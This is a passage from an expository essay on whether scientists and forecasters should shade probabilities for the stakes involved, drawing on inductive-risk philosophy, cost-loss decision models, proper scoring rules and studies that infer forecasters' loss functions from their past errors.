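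Isaac Levi disagreed with both Rudner and Jeffrey. In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), first published in 1960, he argued that scientists can and should accept hypotheses without bringing in their own values, though he did not claim to have a complete theory. Henschen explains that Levi separates deciding what to believe from deciding how to act, and thinks that only decisions about action require value judgments about consequences. The analyst might then accept the 1% model as the better account of the world while a regulator prepares for 10%. This keeps caution out of her beliefs, but if she publishes only the accepted model's 1%, the regulator never learns that she gives the other model a one in five chance of being right.

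### Values in the data and the models

Jeffrey's proposal concerns the last step of an inquiry. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) argues that value judgments also enter earlier, when scientists choose methods, classify data and interpret results. "Inductive risk" is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Douglas's main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and reached different tumour counts each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 used a new classification system and still had to settle disagreements by majority vote. Counting every borderline case as cancer protects the public but risks needless regulation, while counting none has the opposite effect.

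The scientists also had to choose a model. Some assumed that dioxin causes no cancer below a threshold dose, and others that the risk shrinks as the dose falls but never disappears. The study had 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect one extra cancer per 100 rats, so an apparent threshold might only reflect the small sample. But nearly all the cancerous livers at the two higher doses also showed acute damage, which probably has a threshold and may have caused the tumours. Countries that assumed a threshold set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States. Douglas concludes that scientists making such choices must weigh the consequences of being wrong.

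Douglas defends an *indirect* role for values, in which they only affect how much evidence a claim needs. She does not think that wanting a claim to be true is a reason to believe it. That would give values a *direct* role, in which they count as reasons to accept the claim. Elliott (2011) describes the distinction between these two roles.

Suppose the analyst's two models are two ways of reading the same 200 records of comparable situations. Two records clearly show a disaster and 18 are borderline. Counting none of the borderline cases gives 2/200, or 1%, and counting all of them gives 20/200, or 10%. If she has to classify each case, and missing a disaster is the worse error, Douglas's argument is a reason to count all 18. But if she gives each borderline case a one in five chance of being a disaster, the expected number of disasters is 2 + 3.6 = 5.6, which is again 2.8%.

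The indirect role makes sense for a yes-or-no claim, where values can raise or lower the standard of proof, but a probability has no such standard to adjust. If the analyst counts all 18 cases because missing a disaster would be terrible, her values raise the published figure just as if she had treated those values as evidence.

Douglas's argument is stronger where readers cannot see the choices. A regulator who receives only the final figure can't correct for a pathologist's habit of calling borderline cases cancer. Henschen replies that the risks of error at each stage add up to the total risk of error in the conclusion. He adds that scientists who can't estimate a stage's risk precisely can still give bounds by counting none of the borderline cases and then all of them. Here the bounds are 1% and 10%. But real studies involve many such choices, and few analysts could vary every one.

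### Hedged claims

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, proposes a general strategy for reporting uncertain results. Scientists can run several models instead of choosing one, report the range of results, or state a result conditionally, such as "if the borderline cases were disasters, the chance is 10%". He wants democratic institutions, not a handful of experts, to set collective goals. He cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) guidance for authors, which matches the form of a claim to six levels of understanding. At the lowest level, authors may just say that a process is poorly understood, and at the highest they give a full probability distribution.

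Douglas objected in 2009 that someone must still make a moral judgment about whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz answers that scientists can weaken a claim until it is as secure as the claim that coal burns, which policymakers rightly take for granted. For example, the analyst can be practically certain that one of her models gives 1% and the other 10%.

Weaker claims are less likely to be wrong but give readers less information. A reader who should take precautions above 5% can't tell what to do from an estimate of "1% to 10%". If the analyst adds that she thinks the 1% model is four times as likely as the 10% model, the reader can calculate a risk of 2.8%, but those weights are much less certain than the fact that coal burns. Betz's strategy works best when the analyst reports both the range and the weights, and makes clear that the weights are her own judgment.

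*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* also defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, using a more general assumption about the form in which they must report. The form matters in the analyst's case. If a template offers only "about 1%" and "about 10%", she can't enter 2.8%, and the stakes may reasonably decide which one she picks. A template that let her enter 2.8% would remove the problem.

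### Acting on a pessimistic distribution

An analyst can also reach a higher figure through decision theory. She may feel unable to give her models any weights, a kind of uncertainty that economists call *ambiguity*. According to Jeffrey, the most influential statisticians of the 1950s thought that scientists often had no reasonable grounds for assigning probabilities to hypotheses. Under the *maxmin* rule of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, a person considers a set of probabilities and chooses the option whose worst expected result across that set is best.

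Suppose the analyst considers every probability from 1% to 10%, and the disaster would cost her 100. Her worst expected loss is 10, so she would pay up to 10 for full insurance, as if her credence were 10%. Now suppose the disaster would cost her nothing, and someone offers her a ticket that pays 100 if it happens. The least favourable probability is now 1%, so she would pay at most 1, although her beliefs about the disaster are the same. If her credence were 10% and she cared only about expected money, she would pay up to 10 for the ticket too.

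In the *robust control* approach of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, a decision-maker has one reference model but distrusts it. She plans as if an opponent could replace it with a worse model, subject to a penalty of θ times the relative entropy between the two (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). The opponent's best move is to multiply the probability of each outcome by exp(loss/θ) and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The table shows the effect on the probability of a disaster that has a 2.8% chance under the reference model.

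| Loss if the disaster happens | Probability she acts on |
|---|---|
| A gain of 1.35θ | 0.7% |
| 0 | 2.8% |
| 1.35θ | 10% |
| 2.7θ | 30% |

Doubling the loss raises the probability she acts on from 10% to 30%, and buying full insurance lowers it to 2.8%, her reference probability. Insurance doesn't make the disaster less likely, so the probability she acts on can't be her credence. She has to calculate it from her reference probability and her losses.

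LINEX forecasts use the same exponential weights, with a equal to 1/θ. Christoffersen and Diebold note the connection to work by Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini on "risk-sensitive" preferences, under which people can predict first and decide afterwards, but their predictions come from a distorted distribution and differ from the conditional mean. In the earlier example with a mean of 100 and a LINEX forecast of 105, the distorted distribution has a mean of 110, and subtracting the opponent's penalty of 5 gives the forecast.

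The statistician Abraham Wald had earlier proposed minimizing the greatest expected loss, and proved that under weak conditions this amounts to acting on a "least favorable" distribution. Jeffrey pointed out that people have different losses, so each person who follows the rule implicitly assumes that the world is the worst possible one for her. Wald granted that nature does not want to harm anyone, but thought it perhaps not unreasonable to behave as if it did. His defence concerns behaviour and gives no reason to think that nature is hostile. Jeffrey accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but knew of no account of when it is. If the analyst can't weigh her models, the honest report of her beliefs is the whole range from 1% to 10%.

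### What stakes can change

Stakes can justify gathering more evidence. Jeffrey illustrates this with Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates defends inquiry even if it may never yield knowledge. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort that a failed inquiry wastes, inquiry is rational even when the chance of success is only 0.001. The value of knowledge gives Socrates a reason to inquire without making success more likely.

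The same is true of the analyst. Suppose the disaster would cost 100 and full protection costs 5. At a 2.8% chance of disaster, protection isn't worth buying. A study that would reveal which model is right has a 20% chance of showing that it is the 10% model. Protection would then save 5 on average, so the study is worth up to 1. If every cost were 1,000 times greater, the study would be worth up to 1,000, but her credence before it would still be 2.8%. Douglas also says that the consequences of error should make scientists more eager to reduce it, though she notes that even a two-year cancer study with 200 rats costs about $3 million.

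Stakes can also justify considering an unlikely model. Suppose a third model gives the disaster a 50% chance, and the analyst thinks the model has a 1% chance of being right. Including it raises her credence from 2.8% to about 3.3%. She might not bother for a minor nuisance, but for a catastrophe the extra half a percentage point could be worth the work. The model's 1% weight must still be based on evidence.

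A forecaster who searches only for alarming models can bias her estimate. To avoid this, she has to lower the estimate slightly whenever a search finds nothing, because she had allowed for the possibility that it would find something. If she raises the estimate after successful searches but leaves it unchanged after failed ones, the stakes influence it through her choice of what to look for.

None of these arguments gives the analyst a reason to move the final number when she can report a credence or a range. *Inductive Risk* describes a similarly limited reading of the argument that applies it mainly to cases where accepting or rejecting a claim has foreseeable practical consequences and scientists can't reasonably withhold judgment or leave the decision to others. An analyst in that position may have to choose between 1% and 10%, and the harm of each error is then a proper reason for her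 choice. Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgments. An analyst who publishes 10% can meet that demand by stating the nine-to-one ratio that led her to it.

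## How users with different costs act on the same probability

A regulator who learns that a disaster has a 2.8% chance still has to decide whether that is high enough to act on. Meteorologists analyse such decisions with the *cost-loss model*. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model back to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. Protecting against an event costs C whether or not the event happens. Someone who doesn't protect loses L only if the event happens.

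| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
| Don't protect | L | 0 |

If the probability of the event is p, protecting costs C for certain, while not protecting has an expected cost of p · L. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when p · L is greater than C, or

p > C/L

The cost-loss ratio C/L is the user's *action threshold*, the probability above which protection is worth its cost. Thompson (1972) uses this rule in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* and cites his 1955 paper with Brier for a formal derivation.

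Thresholds are often low in practice. Richardson lists estimates of 0.03 for people drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

### Counting caution twice

Suppose a river has a 3% chance of flooding tonight. Without protection, a bookseller, a restaurant owner and a factory manager would each lose $100,000 in a flood, so each has an expected loss of $3,000. The bookseller can protect her stock by carrying it upstairs, which would cost $1,000. The restaurant owner would have to close for the evening at a cost of $5,000, and the factory manager would have to stop production at a cost of $20,000.

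Now suppose the forecaster believes 3% but reports 10% to be on the safe side.

| User | Cost-loss ratio | Best choice at 3% | Choice after hearing 10% | Added expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookseller | 1% | Protect | Protect | $0 |
| Restaurant owner | 5% | Don't protect | Protect | $2,000 |
| Factory manager | 20% | Don't protect | Don't protect | $0 |

Only the restaurant owner changes her decision. She spends $5,000 to avoid an expected loss of $3,000, which she believes is $10,000.

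The forecaster has counted caution twice by raising the probability because floods are so harmful. The restaurant owner's threshold already allows for that harm. She would act on a probability as low as 6% because a flood would cost her 20 times as much as closing for the evening. Exaggerating the probability from 3% to 10% can change only the decisions of people whose ratios lie between those two figures, including many of Richardson's orchardists, and it makes each of them worse off on average.

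Jeffrey proposed that scientists report probabilities and leave decisions to users, which avoids this fault. *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* (2014), an invited talk to the American Meteorological Society, likewise calls the probability format essential for separating the forecaster's role from the user's.

The same fault can affect regulation. Nichols and Zeckhauser write in *The Perils of Prudence* that if one set of assumptions implies one cancer case per 100,000 people and another implies one per 10,000, most agencies use the second, even if it is much less likely to be accurate. An agency that then applies a strict limit because cancer is so harmful has been cautious in both the estimate and the limit.

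Upper-bound risk estimates lead to overinvestment in risk control but also to lower health risks, according to a National Academies discussion. If the budget is fixed, however, National Academies authors point out that cautious estimates can make health worse by shifting money towards uncertain risks. Suppose an agency can remove only one of two hazards. The first is expected to kill 50 people, with an upper bound of 60, and the second is expected to kill 30, with an upper bound of 300. An agency that ranks hazards by their upper bounds will remove the second, and the expected number of deaths will be 20 higher than if it had removed the first.

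An agency can be just as protective by putting the caution in its threshold for acting. The National Academies text describes a 1978 proposal by Page, who thought failing to regulate a hazardous substance usually costs society far more than regulating a safe one. He proposed treating a substance as hazardous if there is "at least a reasonable doubt" of its safety. This rule is strict without requiring anyone to raise the risk estimate.

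Exaggerating a probability can improve a decision when a user's own threshold is too high. Suppose a flood at the factory would also release chemicals that cause $900,000 of damage downstream. With that damage counted, the right threshold is 2%, but a manager who considers only his own losses will wait until the probability reaches 20%. The forecaster could make him act by reporting 25%, but the restaurant owner would hear the same figure and close unnecessarily. A law that made the factory pay for the downstream damage would lower the manager's threshold to 2% without misleading anyone.

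### Undoing the exaggeration

A user who knows how a forecaster exaggerates can correct for it. Turning 3% into 10% multiplies the odds by about 3.6. If the forecaster always exaggerates by this factor, the restaurant owner can multiply the odds of her own threshold by 3.6 too, which moves it from 5% to about 16%. The published 10% is below her new threshold, so she makes the same decision she would have made on hearing 3%.

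If she doesn't know the rule but has a long record of forecasts and outcomes, she can work out which published figure would have been her best threshold. *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* describes a method for doing this that works for forecasting systems of any quality. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, warns that a threshold chosen from past performance may do worse in future if conditions change or the record is too short. There is no such record for a disaster that has never happened, so a user who hears 10% can't tell whether to act at her own threshold or a higher one.

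### The value of a forecast to different users

Richardson measures what a forecasting system is worth to a user by comparing three average expenses. A user with no forecasts, who knows only how often the event happens, either always protects or never does, whichever is cheaper. A user with perfect forecasts protects only when the event is coming. The expense of a user with real forecasts usually lies between these two, and the *relative economic value* of the forecasts is

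V = (expense without forecasts − expense with the forecasts) / (expense without forecasts − expense with perfect forecasts)

Perfect forecasts have a value of 1. Forecasts that save the user nothing have a value of 0, and forecasts that leave her worse off have a negative value.

Suppose that on 900 nights out of 1,000 the river has a 3% chance of flooding, and on the other 100 it has a 50% chance. It will flood on about 77 nights. Without forecasts, the restaurant owner's best policy is to close every night for $5,000, since staying open would cost her $7,700 a night on average. With perfect forecasts she would close on 77 nights, at an average of $385. With accurate probabilities she closes only on the 100 dangerous nights, and her average expense is

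0.1 × $5,000 + 0.9 × $3,000 = $3,200

The value of the forecasts to her is therefore (5,000 − 3,200)/(5,000 − 385), or 0.39. The table gives the value to users with other ratios, and the value to each user if the forecaster says 10% whenever the probability is 3%.

| Cost-loss ratio | Value of accurate probabilities | Value when 3% becomes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.39 | 0 |
| 7.7% | 0.60 | 0 |
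| 20% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |

The exaggerated forecasts are worth nothing to the restaurant owner because she closes every night with them, as she would have without them. Even accurate forecasts are worth nothing to the bookseller, who should always protect, or to someone with a ratio of 60%, who should never protect. They are worth most to a user whose ratio equals the event's frequency, 7.7%, because always protecting and never protecting cost her the same, so knowing the frequency does not help her choose.

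Richardson found that five-day yes/no rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts gave users with ratios near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but had no value for users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts from the Centre's ensemble, a set of forecasts run from slightly different starting conditions, helped a much wider range of users, as long as they acted at the right probability. In an example from Richardson's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, a user with a ratio of 0.1 obtained 40% of the possible value by acting when the forecast probability was at least 10%, and none by waiting until it exceeded 50%.

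A yes/no forecast also has a threshold, but the forecaster chooses it. *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (Carter, 1972) assumes that forecasters predict whichever outcome is more likely. This means deciding for the whole community as if everyone had a cost-loss ratio of 0.5, far higher than any of Richardson's examples.

### Proper scores as averages over users

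The cost-loss model also gives a practical meaning to proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best to report their credences. If L is 1, a user's threshold θ equals her cost of protecting. If she protects and the event doesn't happen, she has wasted θ. If she doesn't protect and the event happens, she loses 1 but has saved θ, so she is 1 − θ worse off than if she had known the outcome.

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) show in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* that every proper score for a yes/no event is, apart from differences of convention, a weighted average of these losses over all possible thresholds. They credit the result to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill and to Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), whose method covers both proper scoring rules and simple choices between two actions.

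The Brier score adds up users' losses across all thresholds, giving each threshold a weight of 2. Suppose a forecaster reports 10% and the event doesn't happen. Users with thresholds between 0 and 10% protected unnecessarily, wasting 0.05 each on average. Multiplying this average by the width of the range, 0.10, and the weight, 2, gives 0.01, which is the Brier score, 0.1². If the event does happen, users with thresholds between 10% and 100% are unprotected and are 0.45 worse off on average. Then 0.45 × 0.90 × 2 gives 0.81, which is (1 − 0.1)².

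The penalty for misreporting works the same way. When the forecaster reports 10% instead of 3%, users with thresholds between the two change their decisions, and their expected loss rises by 0.035 on average. Multiplying this by 0.07, the width of that range, and by 2 gives 0.0049, the squared distance between 10% and 3%. Each user does best by acting on the forecaster's true credence, so honest reporting gives the best expected score however the evaluator weights different users. The philosopher Levinstein explains that averaging the losses from the decisions a person might base on a credence produces a proper score.

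Other proper scores give more weight to some users than to others. The logarithmic score weights each threshold by 1/[θ · (1 − θ)], so a user with a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one with a threshold of 50%. This is why it penalizes errors in small probabilities much more heavily than the Brier score does. The asymmetric score described earlier penalizes a complete miss twice as heavily as a complete false alarm. Its weights are 6(1 − θ), so it gives more weight to users with low thresholds.

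An evaluator can plot two forecasters' average losses at every threshold before choosing a score. If one forecaster does better at every threshold, she does better under every proper score. If the two curves cross, the ranking depends on which users the evaluator cares about most.

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, credit the meteorologist Allan Murphy with discovering in 1966 that the Brier skill score measures the overall value of forecasts to users spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios. But real users tend to have low ratios. One set of forecasts for heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, yet the users who benefited most obtained about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

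### Limits of the model

When protection is only partial, the user should divide its cost by the loss it prevents. If $5,000 of sandbags would prevent 60% of the restaurant's $100,000 loss, the threshold probability is $5,000/$60,000, or 8.3%, rather than the 5% for full protection.

The rule also assumes that the user cares only about her average expense over many decisions. Thompson considers users with little capital, who want to avoid a run of losses that would ruin them. Richardson handles this by replacing money with *utility*, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the user. If $100,000 is all the restaurant owner has, and she values money by its square root, her threshold falls from 5% to about 2.5%, so she should close at a 3% chance of flooding. Her threshold then already includes her aversion to risk, and a forecaster who raises the probability because many users are risk-averse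 counts it twice.

Some losses have no obvious price. Thompson treats lives saved as a benefit in addition to his dollar totals. Palmer and Richardson include human suffering in L but accept that someone must in principle be able to put a number on it. Richardson suggests asking the user at what probability she would be indifferent between paying for protection and taking the risk. Her answer is the threshold, so she doesn't have to price anything. Some surveys about AI include similar threshold questions. The method relies on people having stable preferences about outcomes they may never have considered.

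In the model, people must decide now, although they can often wait for a better forecast. In *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast*, Jewson, Scher and Messori extend the model to include the option to wait.

One person may also have to choose for everyone, like the governor in Palmer and Richardson's example who must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city. Suppose a mayor can only close the whole riverfront or leave it open. Closing it costs the three businesses $26,000 in total and prevents a loss of $300,000, so her threshold is 8.7%. At 3% she should leave it open, with an expected loss of $9,000, although the bookseller would rather protect. If the forecaster reports 10% instead, the mayor closes the riverfront, and the exaggeration costs $17,000, compared with $2,000 when each business decides for itself. A company that decides how much risk to accept from an AI model also chooses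 one threshold for everyone the model might harm.

### Warnings instead of probabilities

All of this assumes that people act on probabilities as the model recommends. If they don't, a forecaster may do more good by deciding when to issue a warning. Nelson and Winter (1960), in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, suggested that better communication could make forecasts more valuable, even without better predictions.

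In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith make a strong case for taking people's reactions into account. They estimate that, in the fable, sending six villagers for an hour costs $60 and losing three sheep costs $600. The boy should therefore call for help whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even if as many as 90% of his calls are false alarms. But the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms.

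In Roulston and Smith's model, the share of people who respond to a warning depends on the probability at which the forecaster issues warnings. In the simplest version the two are equal, so if the forecaster warns at 30%, 30% of people respond. They also assume that every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common. If the warning threshold is t, the share of events that come with a warning is 1 − t², and the share of losses prevented is t · (1 − t²).

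A forecaster who warns whenever the probability reaches 1% warns of nearly every event, but only 1% of people respond, so the warnings prevent about 1% of losses. A 90% threshold prevents 17%. If protection costs almost nothing, the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, which prevents 38%. The UK's severe weather service used 60% for its early warnings. Roulston and Smith suggest that people's intolerance of false alarms might justify this threshold, which otherwise seems far too high for events with low cost-loss ratios.

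The best warning threshold is lower when users are more patient. In one case with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, it is about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts the average expense by more than half. For rare events and very impatient users, the saving is under 5%, because these users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which are rare for such events. The model is idealized, and Roulston and Smith acknowledge that nobody understands well how compliance depends on the warning threshold.

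Their argument supports warning less often than the cost-loss ratio suggests, but not reporting a 3% risk as 10%. A forecaster needs an honest probability to decide whether to warn, and exaggerating it would cause more of the false alarms that make people stop responding. Warnings alone also leave out users with low thresholds. The bookseller should move her stock when the chance of a flood is above 1%, but if the forecaster warns only at 58%, she will hear nothing in time unless the forecaster also publishes the probability.

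## Inferring a forecaster's loss function from past errors

Users can undo a forecaster's exaggeration only if they know how large it is, and forecasters rarely tell them. If she has published many forecasts of something that people later measure, such as inflation or rainfall, her past errors show whether her forecasts tend to be too high or too low, but not why. A forecaster whose numbers are usually too high may think low forecasts do more harm, or her own expectations may be too high.

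Economists met this problem when they tested whether professional forecasters are *rational*, meaning that they make the best use of what they know. The standard test, introduced by Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz in 1969, fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the forecast. A forecaster passes if the line's intercept is zero and its slope is one, so that nobody could improve her forecasts by shifting or stretching them. Many forecasters fail. But the test assumes squared error, as Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann point out in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005). When that assumption is wrong, the test can fail a rational forecaster or pass an irrational one.

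Suppose a forecaster's model overstates economic growth by half a point, and she subtracts half a point because she is afraid of forecasting too high. Her errors average zero, so she passes the rationality test even though her model is faulty. A colleague with a perfect model who subtracts the same half point fails. Elliott and colleagues calculate that if the loss is asymmetric enough, a misuse of information as large as 3.5 standard errors can go almost undetected, while a fully rational forecaster can have a 90% chance of failing.

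### Solving for the cost ratio

The same economists had already turned the test round. Instead of assuming a loss function and asking whether the forecasts are rational, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, assume that the forecasts are rational and ask which loss function would explain them. (The published version is *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005).) They consider losses of the form

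α · |e|ᵖ if the forecast was too low

(1 − α) · |e|ᵖ if the forecast was too high

where |e| is the size of the error. The exponent p sets how fast the loss grows with the error. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the asymmetry, so a forecast that is too low costs α/(1 − α) times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. With p = 1 this is lin-lin loss. With p = 2 it is a lopsided version of squared error, often called quad-quad loss, and α = 1/2 then gives ordinary squared error.

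The simplest case is lin-lin loss, where the best forecast is the α quantile, so in the long run a share α of the outcomes should fall below it. The observed share is the estimate of α. If 14 of 20 outcomes fell below the forecast, the estimate is 0.70, and the forecaster acts as if forecasting too low were 7/3 times as bad as forecasting too high by the same amount.

That estimate is very rough, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 0.10. A 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 0.50 to 0.90, which corresponds to cost ratios from 1 to 9. If 56 of 80 outcomes fell below the forecast, the interval would shrink to between 0.60 and 0.80, or cost ratios from 1.5 to 4, but a quarterly survey takes 20 years to produce 80 outcomes. The loss functions of very cautious forecasters are the hardest to infer. If a forecaster always reports her 99th percentile, there is an 82% chance that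 all 20 outcomes fall below her forecasts. The estimate of α is then 1, which would mean that she loses nothing by forecasting too high.

Some value of α will fit any consistent bias, so the share of outcomes below the forecast can't by itself separate caution from misjudgment. A test of rationality compares forecasts made in conditions that the forecaster could have told apart in advance. Suppose she made ten of her 20 forecasts while unemployment was rising and ten while it was falling. If seven outcomes in each group fell below the forecast, α = 0.70 fits both. If all ten did in the first group and only four in the second, the implied values are 1 and 0.4. When the total is 14, a split this uneven arises by chance only about 1% of the time, so either she misread the unemployment figures or her loss function changes with unemployment. Elliott and colleagues check several pieces of information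 at once, with a statistic that grows as the implied values of α differ more.

This check often misses real faults when the record is short. Suppose the forecaster unintentionally reports her 90th percentile when unemployment is rising and her median when it is falling. With ten forecasts of each kind, an exact test at the 5% level would detect the inconsistency only about 30% of the time.

The analyst also has to choose p, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. Under quad-quad loss, the estimate of α is the share of the total absolute error that came from forecasts that were too high. Suppose the 14 high forecasts were each too high by 1 and the six low ones were too low by 3. The errors add up to 14 and 18, so α is 14/32, or 0.44. For errors of equal size, lin-lin loss implies that low forecasts are 2.3 times as bad as high ones, while quad-quad loss implies that high forecasts are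 1.3 times as bad as low ones.

### Budget deficits and output growth

The 2002 paper applies the method to forecasts of government budget balances, as a percentage of GDP, from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The IMF forecasts cover the G7 countries from 1976 to 1995, with 20 observations for each. The OECD forecasts cover only France, Germany, Italy and the UK, with 18 to 21 observations for each. Both organizations published one forecast in May for the current year and another in October for the next year.

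In the IMF's current-year forecasts for Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, the budget turned out better than predicted in 15 or 17 years out of 20. If the IMF's loss was lin-lin, α is 0.25 or 0.15, so the IMF acted as if an overly optimistic forecast were three to six times as bad as an equally pessimistic one. Canada's forecasts leaned the other way, with an α of 0.65, and France's leaned neither way.

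Elliott and colleagues counted 36 rejections of rationality at the 5% level when they weighted over- and under-prediction equally, but only seven when they let α take whatever value fitted best. They tested each series of forecasts several times with different sets of information, so the rejections are not independent. Quad-quad loss gave a similar fall, from 40 to seven. Part of the fall comes from the method itself, because a free α absorbs any steady bias. It could not absorb errors that the forecasters' own information predicted, but such errors are hard to detect with 20 observations. Elliott and colleagues advise caution because the samples are so small.

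Their later paper uses the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Of 512 people who had forecast the growth of nominal output since 1968, it keeps the 108 with at least 20 forecasts. Ninety of them forecast too low on average, and the average error across all 108 was 0.6 percentage points at an annual rate. Assuming squared-error loss, 29 failed a test for bias at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about five. That count uses growth figures as revised by 2005. With the figures available soon after each quarter, only 10 failed, so some of the apparent bias comes from later revisions.

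Elliott and colleagues then ran the broader tests under quad-quad loss. The table covers four of the paper's seven sets of information and shows how many of the 108 forecasters failed at the 5% level for each.

| Information the errors should not depend on | Revised figures, equal costs | Revised figures, any α | Early figures, equal costs | Early figures, any α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last error | 36 | 8 | 30 | 14 |
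| Size of last error | 32 | 5 | 19 | 5 |
| Gap between forecast and last outcome | 42 | 13 | 36 | 14 |
| Recent errors, last change in growth, and that gap | 59 | 8 | 56 | 9 |

With α free, most of the counts are near the five expected by chance. The exceptions include the test using the gap between the forecast and the last outcome, which 13 or 14 forecasters still failed, so a few may really have misjudged how far growth would move.

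Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, overestimating growth is 1.5 times as bad as underestimating it by the same amount. Elliott and colleagues consider an asymmetry this modest believable, whereas values near zero would have made asymmetric loss an implausible explanation for the errors.

According to the paper, these tests also have little power with so few forecasts per person, so passing them does not show that a forecaster is rational. Forecasters may also shade their numbers for reasons other than asymmetric loss. For example, analysts whose fees depend on clients' opinion of their skill may slant their forecasts to influence that opinion. The paper also cites a 1991 study in which commercial interest-rate forecasts did very badly under squared error but were good at predicting the direction of change, which matters more for trading profits.

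Data other than the forecasts themselves would provide better evidence that costs are involved. The paper takes a first step by using the Livingston survey, which records where each forecaster works. The estimates for six academics were closer to one-half than those for 12 industry economists and 15 bankers. None of the academics failed a joint test of rationality and equal costs at the 10% level, while one industry economist and six bankers did. This is consistent with academics having the least to lose from errors in a particular direction, but the groups are very small. The paper ends by calling for data on the costs of errors of each size and direction.

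### Testing without choosing a loss function

If the loss depends only on the error, and only the mean of the distribution changes over time, Granger's constant makes it possible to test whether forecasts are optimal without choosing a loss function. The errors may average something other than zero, but nothing the forecaster knew should predict them. Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, applied this test to 84 quarters of inflation forecasts from 1983 to 2003, using the median forecast in the professional survey each quarter. The forecasts were too high by 0.35 points on average, far more than chance would explain. But the errors were not significantly correlated with those of the previous 12 quarters, so a constant correction under some unknown loss function could explain the bias.

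The test can be extended to cases where the spread of the distribution also changes, as long as its shape stays the same and the loss makes the correction a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, as lin-lin loss does. The forecast is then always the same quantile of the distribution. An analyst who doesn't know which quantile can still check that nothing the forecaster knew predicts whether the outcome falls above or below the forecast.

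### Two readings of the Federal Reserve's forecasts

A forecaster's loss from a given error may also depend on circumstances. Patton and Timmermann (2007), in *Testing Forecast Optimality under Unknown Loss*, studied the Federal Reserve's forecasts of US output growth. They rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were optimal under a loss that depends only on the forecast error. The forecasts were consistent with optimality if the Fed's loss is greater when it overpredicts growth than when it underpredicts it, particularly when growth is low.

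Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2021), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, reached a partly different result with 176 quarters of Fed growth forecasts from 1969 to 2012. They estimated which quantile the forecasts represent, without first proposing a loss function. Forecasts made near the end of the previous quarter corresponded to the 59th percentile, with a standard error of four percentage points. The researchers rejected the hypothesis that these forecasts were medians (p = 0.02), so the Fed's late forecasts tended to be slightly too high. Under lin-lin loss, this would mean forecasting growth too low brings a greater loss than forecasting it too high by the same amount.

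For forecasts made in the middle of the quarter, no single percentile fitted well, but a percentile that rises with the forecast did. Under the estimated formula, a forecast of no growth is about the 46th percentile, a forecast of 4% about the 63rd and a forecast of 6% about the 71st.

Both studies found that the Fed's forecasts lean less towards high growth when growth is weak. Their results differ for ordinary times, perhaps because Patton and Timmermann let the loss depend on actual growth, while Schmidt and colleagues let the percentile depend on forecast growth. Neither result proves that the Fed's staff were weighing the consequences of errors. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that forecasters may have overreacted to news, or underestimated how strongly policy would pull growth back towards its long-run trend.

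The same pattern appeared in computer forecasts. Schmidt and colleagues examined 2,192 daily forecasts of rainfall in London from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Expectiles are the best forecasts under quad-quad loss. No constant expectile fitted the data, but one that rose with the amount of rain forecast did. By their formula, a forecast of 1 mm is about the 42% expectile and a forecast of 10 mm about the 70% expectile, so predictions of heavy rain are exaggerated. The people who tune the model may feel that missing a storm is worse than a false alarm. They may also believe that its forecasts should vary as much as real rainfall does. Good forecasts vary less than the outcomes they predict, so forcing the two to match exaggerates the extremes even if nobody is being cautious.

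### The functional without the loss

Schmidt and colleagues argue that forecasts and outcomes can at best identify the functional a forecaster reports, not the loss function behind it. Many loss functions have the same optimal forecast, as all those in the Bregman family do.

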